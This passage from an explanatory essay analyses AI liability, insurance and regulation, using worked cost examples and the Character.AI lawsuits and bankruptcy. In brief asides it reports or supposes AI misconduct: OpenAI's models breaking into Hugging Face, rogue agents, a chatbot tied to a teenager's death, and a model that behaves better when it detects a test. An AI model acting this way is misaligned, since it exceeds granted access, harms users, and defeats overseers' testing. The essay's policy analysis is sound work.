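The benefit per dollar rises to 1.2, so the firm buys the measure. The firm would break even if victims won compensation in 37.5% of accidents, so liability has to work fairly often, but not every time, to make the measure worth buying.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI is similar.

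Suppose a developer sells a coding agent to hospitals. Each year there is a 10% chance that criminals will use a flaw in the agent's code to steal patients' records, which would cost the patients $100 million. Scanning the code for flaws costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 5%. Training the agent to write safer code costs another $2 million a year and cuts it further, to 2%. The last three columns show the total the developer expects to pay, in millions of dollars a year.

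| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm | Strict liability | Negligence, court requires both | Negligence, court requires only scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Scanning | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Scanning and training | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Taking both precautions is best for society because it minimizes the total cost of precautions and harm. Strict liability leads the developer to take both. Negligence does too if the court requires both, but the patients then bear the remaining $2 million of harm.

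The rules differ when precautions are hard for a court to judge. A court can tell from records whether the developer scanned the code, but it needs expertise in methods that change every few months to decide whether the developer trained the agent well enough. If the court considers only scanning, the developer will do only that, and the expected harm will be $5 million instead of $2 million. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to judge the precautions, only whether the agent caused the theft and how much harm the theft did.

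Strict liability also affects how widely a developer sells a product. Trout distinguishes how carefully a firm does something from how much it does, as with how carefully someone drives and how far. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has met the standard of care pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it has no reason to keep the agent out of hospitals where the risk outweighs the benefit.

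The main argument against strict liability is that it can discourage useful products, since a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Strict liability can also make other people less careful. A hospital that expects the developer to pay for every theft has less reason to install security updates, much as compensation gave coal miners less reason to prop up the roof.

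### Proving cause and dividing the blame

Under either rule, victims have to prove what caused their loss. If patients could trace only one theft in five to the agent, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $2 million a year with no precautions, $3 million with scanning and $4.4 million with both, so it would take no precautions. Tracing may be hardest when many AI agents interact, and Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many of the resulting harms.

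Even when an AI system clearly caused the harm, the developer and the deployer may each blame the other. Trout sees a growing consensus among scholars that developers can usually prevent losses more cheaply than users can, which is a reason to make developers pay. In Tsoy's model, it matters little which company pays as long as a contract settles how much safety work each one does. Without such a contract, splitting the loss equally gives each company only half the incentive to prevent it. A measure that costs one company $1 and prevents $1.50 in losses would save that company only 75 cents.

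Some developers have promised to cover part of their customers' losses, an arrangement called an indemnity. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI both said they would defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over AI output and pay the resulting costs. Microsoft's indemnity covered only customers who kept its content filters and other safeguards on, which gave them a reason to use those safeguards.

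These promises were about copyright and would not have covered a theft of patients' records. Software contracts more often limit what the seller owes, commonly to about a year's fees. The limit doesn't bind the patients, who never signed the contract. But if they sue the hospital and win, the hospital may be unable to recover the money from the developer.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company tends to take too little care.

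In the hospital example, the problem affects the two liability rules differently. The table assumes that the court can judge both precautions, and that the assets shown are what the developer has left after paying for those precautions.

| Developer's assets | Precautions under strict liability | Precautions under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Scanning and training | Scanning and training |
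| $50 million | Scanning | Scanning and training |
| $30 million | None | None |

With $50 million in assets, the developer can lose only half of what a theft costs. Under strict liability, the training costs $2 million but saves the developer only $1.5 million. Under negligence, it saves $2.5 million, because a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing. Negligence can therefore work better when a firm's assets fall somewhat short of the harm it could cause, provided the court knows what to require, but neither rule works for a firm with very little to lose.

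Trout thought an award of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, could bankrupt many AI start-ups. Their main assets were algorithms, brands and skilled staff. Staff can leave a failing company, and the other assets may be hard to sell. Anthropic is no longer at risk from an award that size, since its November share sale alone raised four times as much.

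Smaller developers would still struggle to pay very large damages. When Trout was writing, the French developer Mistral was valued at about $6 billion and had annual revenue of about $30 million, and the Canadian developer Cohere had annual revenue of about $100 million. Even a company that had grown tenfold since then would struggle to pay $20 billion. Trout considered Elon Musk's xAI safer than other start-ups, partly because of Musk's personal fortune. But shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's damages, so victims would depend on Musk choosing to rescue the company.

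Trout also argues that the theory is too simple because it counts only the assets a company has now. A company that expects large future profits would lose those in a bankruptcy too, so it may take more care to avoid one. This incentive is weaker for companies that are already failing.

### Charging for near misses

No developer could pay for the worst AI disasters, and some of them might leave no courts to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened.

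Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a near miss that does $10 million of harm, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion.

1. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year ($10 trillion ÷ 100,000).
2. The court can collect only after a near miss, which happens on average once in 100 years.
3. To charge the developer $100 million a year on average, the court has to award $10 billion in punitive damages for each near miss.

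Suppose a $20 million measure would halve both risks for a developer worth $1 trillion. Under ordinary liability, the measure saves the developer about $5 million a year, a return of about 25 cents per dollar spent. Almost all of that saving comes from the lower chance of losing the whole company. The punitive damages add $50 million a year to the saving, which raises the return to about $2.75 per dollar.

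American courts could not award such damages today. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 1,000 times the compensation. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages and that many people doubt his proposals are politically viable.

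A more basic objection is that developers might prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. A filter that halved the number of near misses would save the developer the same amount in punitive damages whether or not it reduced the risk of disaster. This is a realistic concern, since BP's Texas City refinery had a record low injury rate the year before it exploded. Weil agrees that developers could have strong incentives to eliminate near misses that would otherwise serve as warnings. He proposes making the damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of a near miss tracks the risk of disaster, so that a developer would pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a disaster less likely.

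That makes the calculation harder, because a court would have to estimate both the chance of something that has never happened and how much that chance depends on the cause of a much smaller accident. If the court's estimate of the first chance were ten times too high, the damages would also be ten times too high. A developer facing a $10 billion penalty would also have a strong reason to hide a near miss, as employers sometimes hide injuries. A small developer could not pay that much. Weil wants developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to Harvard College's announcement of a talk he gave in February 2026.

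Legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. This is a good argument where victims can prove their case and collect damages. It is weaker for catastrophes, where his proposal depends on estimates that courts may be no better than regulators at making.

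### American law in late 2026

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than write new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would be more effective. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't specify what would happen to those that failed to.

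It is unclear whether existing law can do this. According to Eastland, few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent goes rogue or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. A developer that expects to win most lawsuits has little financial reason to prevent the accidents that lead to them.

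Members of Congress have proposed filling some of these gaps. A bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, with civil and criminal penalties, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Market pressure protects third parties least, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

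These bills also show a weakness in the administration's position, since making liability work may require new law. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports making AI companies pay for the damage they cause, but objects to treating this as an argument against regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who points out that someone still has to pass laws specific to AI or work out how to apply the old ones.

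A German court was more willing to hold an AI company responsible. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court ruled Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The ruling is a limited guide to liability for rogue agents, because Google wrote and published the summaries itself, with no deployer in between.

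### Character.AI

The lawsuits against Character.AI are the clearest test so far of whether liability makes an AI company safer. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. In *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, Nolan (2026) reports the families' claim that the two left Google after it refused to release a chatbot they had built. If so, a start-up took a risk that a much richer company had declined, as Shavell's theory would predict, though Google may have had other reasons for refusing.

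In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, claiming that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Other families brought similar cases.

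A federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. On 29 October, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In January 2026, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The cases settled before trial, so no court decided what a chatbot company owes its users.

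The lawsuits probably changed the company's conduct. The ban was a major restriction on its product, and it came a year after Garcia sued. But the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children, and state officials were pressing for age checks, so liability doesn't fully explain the change. OpenAI, which faced similar lawsuits, also added protections for young users.

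Liability is supposed to make a company careful before anyone is hurt, because the company expects to pay for the harm. Character.AI offered its chatbots to minors for years before it imposed the ban, which came 20 months too late for Setzer. Market pressure should protect customers, as Character.AI's users were, better than it protects strangers, but a teenager who is attached to a chatbot is unlikely to stop using it because it is dangerous.

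Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems alone look sufficient to explain the filing. According to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that the market or the courts bankrupt AI companies for being unsafe.

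Character.ai's bankruptcy does show how little may be left for victims. In 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google rehired the founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. In December 2026, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property. A bankruptcy judge must approve both of these deals, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

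The winning bid for Character.AI's app and ongoing business includes only $24.7 million in cash, and some private lawsuits continue, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million brings the total to less than $45 million, but the company had more than $50 million of debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Unless the company has other money or insurance, there will probably be too little cash to pay both its other creditors and anyone who wins a case against it now. The families who settled had an advantage because Google was also a defendant.

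The buyer may not have to pay for past harm either. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. This makes the assets worth more to a buyer, which helps creditors, but it leaves victims with nobody to pursue once the sale proceeds run out.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed Character.AI's planned sale, mainly because it included users' private chats. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that they also told the court the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state laws require. Character.AI has since said it will not transfer under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer.

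Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret. If Smirks and Pangs owns little besides the chatbot platform, it will have as little to lose from a lawsuit as Character.AI did.

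## Insurance for AI harm

A court can make a company pay for an accident only after it happens, but an insurer charges for the risk every year. Suppose a company that runs AI agents for hospitals has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident and having to pay for it. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. An insurer might charge 30% more than that to cover its expenses and profit:

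premium = chance of accident × size of claim × 1.3 = $1.3 million

The company's managers may well have left before any accident happens, but they have to pay the premium out of this year's budget. Insurance can therefore give them a reason to care about a loss they would otherwise not expect to face.

Insurance can also make the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident. This problem, called moral hazard, may also have arisen from workers' compensation in American coal mines. Suppose a safety measure costs $300,000 a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The table shows what the company would save by adopting the measure.

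| Company's position | Yearly saving | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, enough assets to pay the whole $50 million | $500,000 | 1.67 |
| No insurance, only $10 million in assets | $100,000 | 0.33 |
| Full insurance, with a premium that ignores the measure | $0 | 0 |
| Full insurance, with a premium that falls with the risk | $650,000 | 2.17 |

Insurance makes the company safer only if the insurer can tell whether it has adopted the measure. If the insurer can, insurance improves safety most at a judgment-proof company, which would otherwise have little to lose. But that company wouldn't choose to buy the insurance, because it would be paying $1.3 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $200,000. This is a strong economic argument for making insurance compulsory.

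### How insurers encourage care

Insurers can judge a customer's risk from its past claims, but these are little help in predicting rare accidents, so for those an insurer has to inspect. Trout's examples are devices that record how people drive and inspections of nuclear power plants. An insurer can also make certain precautions a condition of cover and refuse to pay a claim if the customer did not take them.

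A deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays, encourages some care without any inspection. But it may have to be large. In the example, if the insurer didn't lower the premium for the safety measure, the deductible would have to be $30 million before the measure paid for itself. The company would then have insurance for only $20 million of a $50 million loss.

Some insurers also pay for safety research. Risks bring in their customers, but once an insurer has set a premium, it saves money on every claim it prevents. Competing insurers benefit from the same research, so they have good reason to fund it together.

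An insurer saves money by preventing claims, but preventing claims doesn't always prevent harm. Trout cites research on insurers that mostly taught employers how to avoid discrimination lawsuits rather than how to avoid discriminating.

Trout, who wrote *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC insures AI agents, so Trout has an interest in the view that insurance makes AI safer. Trout discloses the affiliation but says the research predates the job and that AIUC did not fund it.

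### The record in other industries

Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds, so that money would be available for environmental damage even if they went bankrupt. Among small producers, environmental outcomes improved substantially and output fell. Most large producers were unaffected, which is consistent with the table, since they already had enough assets to pay. The fall in output suggests that some wells had been worth drilling only because someone else might have to pay for the cleanup.

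Car insurance seems to have made cars safer and drivers less careful. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute's ratings stay reliable because insurers lose money when the ratings are wrong. But Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. The institute can learn something about every car of a design by crashing one, but insurers have to monitor each driver separately. An AI insurer could test a model once for all the companies that use it, but it would still need to know how each company used it.

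Since 1975, if an accident at an American nuclear plant costs more than the operator's insurance covers, all competing operators have had to contribute. According to Trout, having to pay only after an accident did not lead them to police one another effectively. They began to do so only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also set up a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and started paying it premiums in advance. It is hard to say how much of the change the premiums caused, because the accident itself must have frightened every operator.

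Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, is the most discouraging precedent. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to improve security. Allen (2026) summarises their findings in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By repaying customers for ransoms, they may also have helped finance the criminals. Schwarcz and Wolff also found, according to Trout, that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about breaches.

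Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replies that cyber insurers lacked the means to check their customers' security and that AI insurers could have them from the start. That may be too hopeful, since cyber insurers had about 20 years and a clear financial reason to develop such checks. Allen's report was paid for by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems.

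Insuring the thousands of companies that use AI is much like cyber insurance, because each customer's systems are hard to inspect and keep changing. Insuring frontier developers is more like insuring nuclear plants, because there are so few that an insurer could examine each one closely. However, their technology changes much faster than a reactor does.

### Exclusions and silent cover

Most companies that use AI have general insurance policies written without AI in mind. If such a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses, insurers call it silent cover. AIUC, which sells AI insurance, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

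Silent cover is bad for safety if the insurer ends up paying, because the insurer has charged nothing for the risk and required no precautions. Customers can't rely on it either. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 700 corporate security chiefs contributed to advice that companies should check how their policies define a "user". A policy that defines it as only an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

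Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers have asked American states for permission to use AI exclusions, and that the states have approved over 80% of these requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover for a claim because someone wrongly blamed AI.

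Insurers that ask for permission to exclude AI harm from their policies won't necessarily do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

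Allen also describes an industry analysis of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight kinds of business insurance. It marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a loss. For example, a cyber policy can cover a privacy breach that the seven other policies exclude.

Allen worries mainly that companies without insurance will use less AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. But an exclusion may improve safety at a rich company, because it moves the company from the third row of the table to the first. A bank that would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has good reason to test the chatbot. A small company with few assets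 moves only to the second row, so it still has little reason to take care, and its victims have no insurer to pay them.

Some insurance law scholars doubt the retreat will last. Allen quotes Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

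### Insurers that specialise in AI

A few insurers already sell policies written for AI. Munich Re agrees with a customer on how accurate an AI system should be, and pays if the system is less accurate than that. Armilla covers losses from invented facts and poor performance, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC covers up to $50 million, but only if the customer's AI agents meet its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check them every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became an AIUC policyholder in February 2026.

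AIUC's founders know the industry well. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee and that Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR. But the company sells the insurance, wrote the standard and publishes research on why businesses need both. This arrangement still has an advantage over an ordinary safety certificate, because a weak standard should eventually cost the insurer money.

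Setting the premium is harder because insurers normally rely on past claims, and AI failures vary too much to have a meaningful average. Allen's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay over copyright.

Claims also go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, the agents behind a two-year-old claim could complete tasks only 1/64 as long as today's agents can. They therefore want insurers to rely more on current tests of each system, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a customer's network. Such tests are sensible for routine errors but less reliable for a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

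AI insurance may attract the riskiest companies, because a company that knows its agents are unreliable has more reason to insure them. Insurers may not be able to tell which companies these are, and if they raise prices for everyone to cover the claims, careful companies stop buying. Economists call this adverse selection. AIUC's testing should help because a careless company is less likely to pass.

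### Losses too large to insure

The companies that train AI models have the hardest losses to insure. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover that settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Anthropic's prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Press accounts differ on how strong this warning is. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) refers in its headline to the capacity of any single insurer, while other coverage describes a risk too large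 for the whole industry. The difference matters because insurers often share a risk that is too large for one of them. But sharing would not be enough for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars, given Trout's estimate that insurers could cover about $20 billion for one company.

Even much smaller losses are expensive to insure if they all happen at once. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models for over 80% of business deployments. The table shows what one insurer might charge the 1,000 companies in an earlier example, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss.

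| | Failures are independent | One flaw would hit every company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Worst plausible year | About $20 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per company | $13,000 | $90,000 |

The first premium adds 30% to the expected claims, as before. For the second, the insurer has to keep $1 billion available. If its investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to collect $80 million on top of the expected $10 million. The higher premium doesn't reward any customer for being careful, because customers can't fix the flaw in the developer's model.

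OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive makes the parent set aside money that can help pay for an accident, but no outsider stands to lose money, so none has a reason to inspect the developer.

Another possibility is to sell the risk to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Investors would want more interest from a developer they considered dangerous, so the bonds could reward caution in the same way as an insurance premium. They would also bring in money from outside the insurance industry, though investors might demand very high interest for a risk they cannot estimate.

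### Compulsory cover for catastrophes

Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to buy insurance, but only for catastrophes. The market already gives developers some incentive to prevent routine harm to customers, and insuring that harm could weaken the incentive. Trout also thinks the insurance must be mandatory because technology start-up founders tend to be overconfident. The developer most willing to build a powerful agent quickly may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, and such a developer is unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily.

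Ideally, a single specialist insurer would cover all the major developers, so that competing insurers would not share the benefit of any safety research it funded. Trout would not let developers satisfy the requirement with a captive, which is an insurer they own themselves.

The proposal works best for disasters that a developer couldn't afford but an insurer could. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster, and could halve that chance for $20 million a year. Without insurance, the start-up would save an average of $2.5 million a year, or about 13 cents per dollar spent. With full insurance and a premium 30% above the expected claims, it would save $65 million a year in premiums, or $3.25 per dollar spent.

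The same cover would do little to prevent a $10 trillion disaster. The testing in the earlier example costs $2 billion a year and halves a 0.10% yearly risk. With cover limited to $20 billion, that testing would reduce the developer's premium by only $13 million, less than one cent per dollar spent. The insurer would have no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $20 billion one, because it would pay the same for either.

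The insurer's power to refuse cover might matter more than the premium. If a developer could not legally operate without insurance, the insurer could insist on a test or a delay, whatever the effect on the premium. Insurers also have long experience of thinking about disasters, and they don't profit from launching a model early. But an insurer that could lose at most $20 billion may not demand precautions that cost several billion a year. Whoever ran the insurer would also have great power over the industry, and developers would have no other insurer.

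The plan also depends on liability law. An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if victims rarely win in court, the premium will be low however dangerous the model is. Trout acknowledges that clear and strict liability makes insurers more likely to prevent harm instead of fighting claims. Even a careful insurer may also not know what to charge for a novel danger. Trout concludes from other industries that insurers can generally price a risk once someone has identified it, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of.

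### A mutual insurer for developers

Developers could also own their insurer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026), a Lawfare article, proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. All three authors work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in AI insurance, though a mutual might not be AIUC's customer.

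Pooling research is the most attractive part of the idea. Five developers could split the cost of the $100 million project described earlier, which none of them would fund alone. Each would pay $20 million and save $60 million, or $3 for each dollar it paid.

Sharing losses is riskier. Suppose five equally rich developers agree to split the cost of any accident. One of them could spend $10 million on a measure that lowers its chance of a $20 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by $20 million.

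| | Developer pays for its own accidents | Five developers split the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to the developer that buys the measure | $20 million | $4 million |
| Saving to the other four | $0 | $16 million |
| Buyer's benefit per dollar | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Under the mutual, the developer no longer has its own reason to buy the measure, but the other four members have a reason to insist on it. The mutual therefore makes the industry safer only if members can inspect one another and enforce their rules. Nuclear operators eventually managed this, but they mostly served different regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A developer might reasonably fear that a rival's inspectors would learn about those methods as well as the safety of its model.

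Members could also agree to be lenient with one another, or write standards that keep out newcomers. Trout wants the government to protect the mutual from competition law in matters of safety, which would make cooperation easier but also remove a check on such abuse.

A rival proposal would make the whole industry liable for losses that the responsible developer could not pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers would then watch one another and might voluntarily set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. But nuclear operators had shared liability for four years before Three Mile Island without policing one another effectively, so it would be risky to rely on AI developers to do so.

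Even a mutual would need someone else to pay for the largest disasters. Allen describes a plan from Trout and colleagues in which about $500 million of private insurance would pay first, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, then the government. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for routine losses and federal cover for extreme ones. If the government charges too little for its layer, it creates moral hazard of its own. Trout and colleagues criticize federal terrorism insurance for this and consider it a subsidy in practice.

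### Putting a price on imaginary disasters

Before anyone can insure an AI catastrophe, they need some idea of what it would cost. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors propose that the American government require insurers to work this out. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) base the idea on an exercise that the US Treasury runs every year for terrorism:

1. Treasury officials write a detailed account of an imaginary attack. In 2026, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.
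2. Insurers estimate what the attack would cost them, including damaged property, lost business and disability claims. Most have had to take part since 2017, although small ones are exempt.
3. They calculate how much of the loss they would pay themselves and how much the government would pay.
4. An outside organisation combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants that released a lot of radioactive material, the estimated loss was more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version would be cheap if its costs were similar.

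Carpenter et al. note that people considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001, yet a market now exists. The exercise can't have contributed much to this, since it began only in 2016, and the government's promise to pay most of the largest losses probably mattered more.

The exercise also estimates only how much a disaster would cost, not how likely it is. For an AI disaster that would cost $240 billion, the expected loss is $24 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 10,000 and $2.4 billion if it is 1 in 100. An insurer can estimate the cost of a given scenario without deciding whether it is plausible, so the exercise need not reduce attention to implausible disasters in the way Carpenter and his co-authors expect underwriting to.

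Another problem is that insurers estimate losses under the policies they have sold. If those policies exclude AI, a devastating scenario might appear to cost the industry very little. An AI version would therefore have to cover the total harm, including harm to uninsured people, which insurers have less experience estimating.

Officials could also fail to imagine the disaster that eventually happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) recommends systematically inventing and refining disaster scenarios to counter the "Lucretius problem", the habit of expecting only what has happened before. This should uncover some dangers that a list of past accidents would miss, and planners might find cheap precautions against them even if the cost estimates were poor.

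Estimating these losses would not by itself give developers a financial reason to prevent them, because a more dangerous developer would not pay more. The estimates would be more useful to an insurer setting premiums for compulsory insurance, or to a court deciding how much a developer should pay for a near miss. Insurers know much less about AI models than about buildings, so the Treasury would probably need developers' help to write realistic scenarios, but developers would have an interest in making them mild.

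## Regulation, subsidies and common standards

Courts and insurers can do little about a disaster that would cost more than the responsible company and its insurer could pay. A regulator can act before the disaster by fining a company for skipping a precaution, and the fine only has to outweigh what the company saved by skipping it.

In an earlier example, $2 billion a year of testing would halve a 0.10% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The developer would get back only $0.5 billion of that, so it gains $1.5 billion a year by not testing. Suppose the law requires the tests, and a regulator catches three quarters of the developers that skip them:

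fine needed = ($2 billion − $0.5 billion) ÷ 0.75 = $2 billion

A developer worth $1 trillion could pay $2 billion, although it could never pay for the disaster.

A rule can also bind every competitor at once. In the race model, a leader with a three-month lead might take only a quarter of full precautions. If a rule made both teams take slightly more than three quarters of full precautions, the rival could no longer catch up by skipping precautions, so the leader could take full precautions and still win. Amodei makes a similar argument for binding rules, saying that even if most companies are safe, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

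### When rules work better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for deciding whether a government should regulate a danger or leave it to the courts: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more about their own products than officials do, which favours liability over rules. But two features of catastrophic AI risk favour rules. No developer could pay for the worst disasters, and victims may be unable to trace smaller ones to a particular model.

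Whether liability or regulation is cheaper to run depends on which companies the government would regulate. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that the legal and other costs of liability come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies too. A regulator could inspect a handful of frontier developers fairly cheaply, but inspecting every business that uses a chatbot would cost much more. Most of those businesses' mistakes are also small enough to leave to customers and courts.

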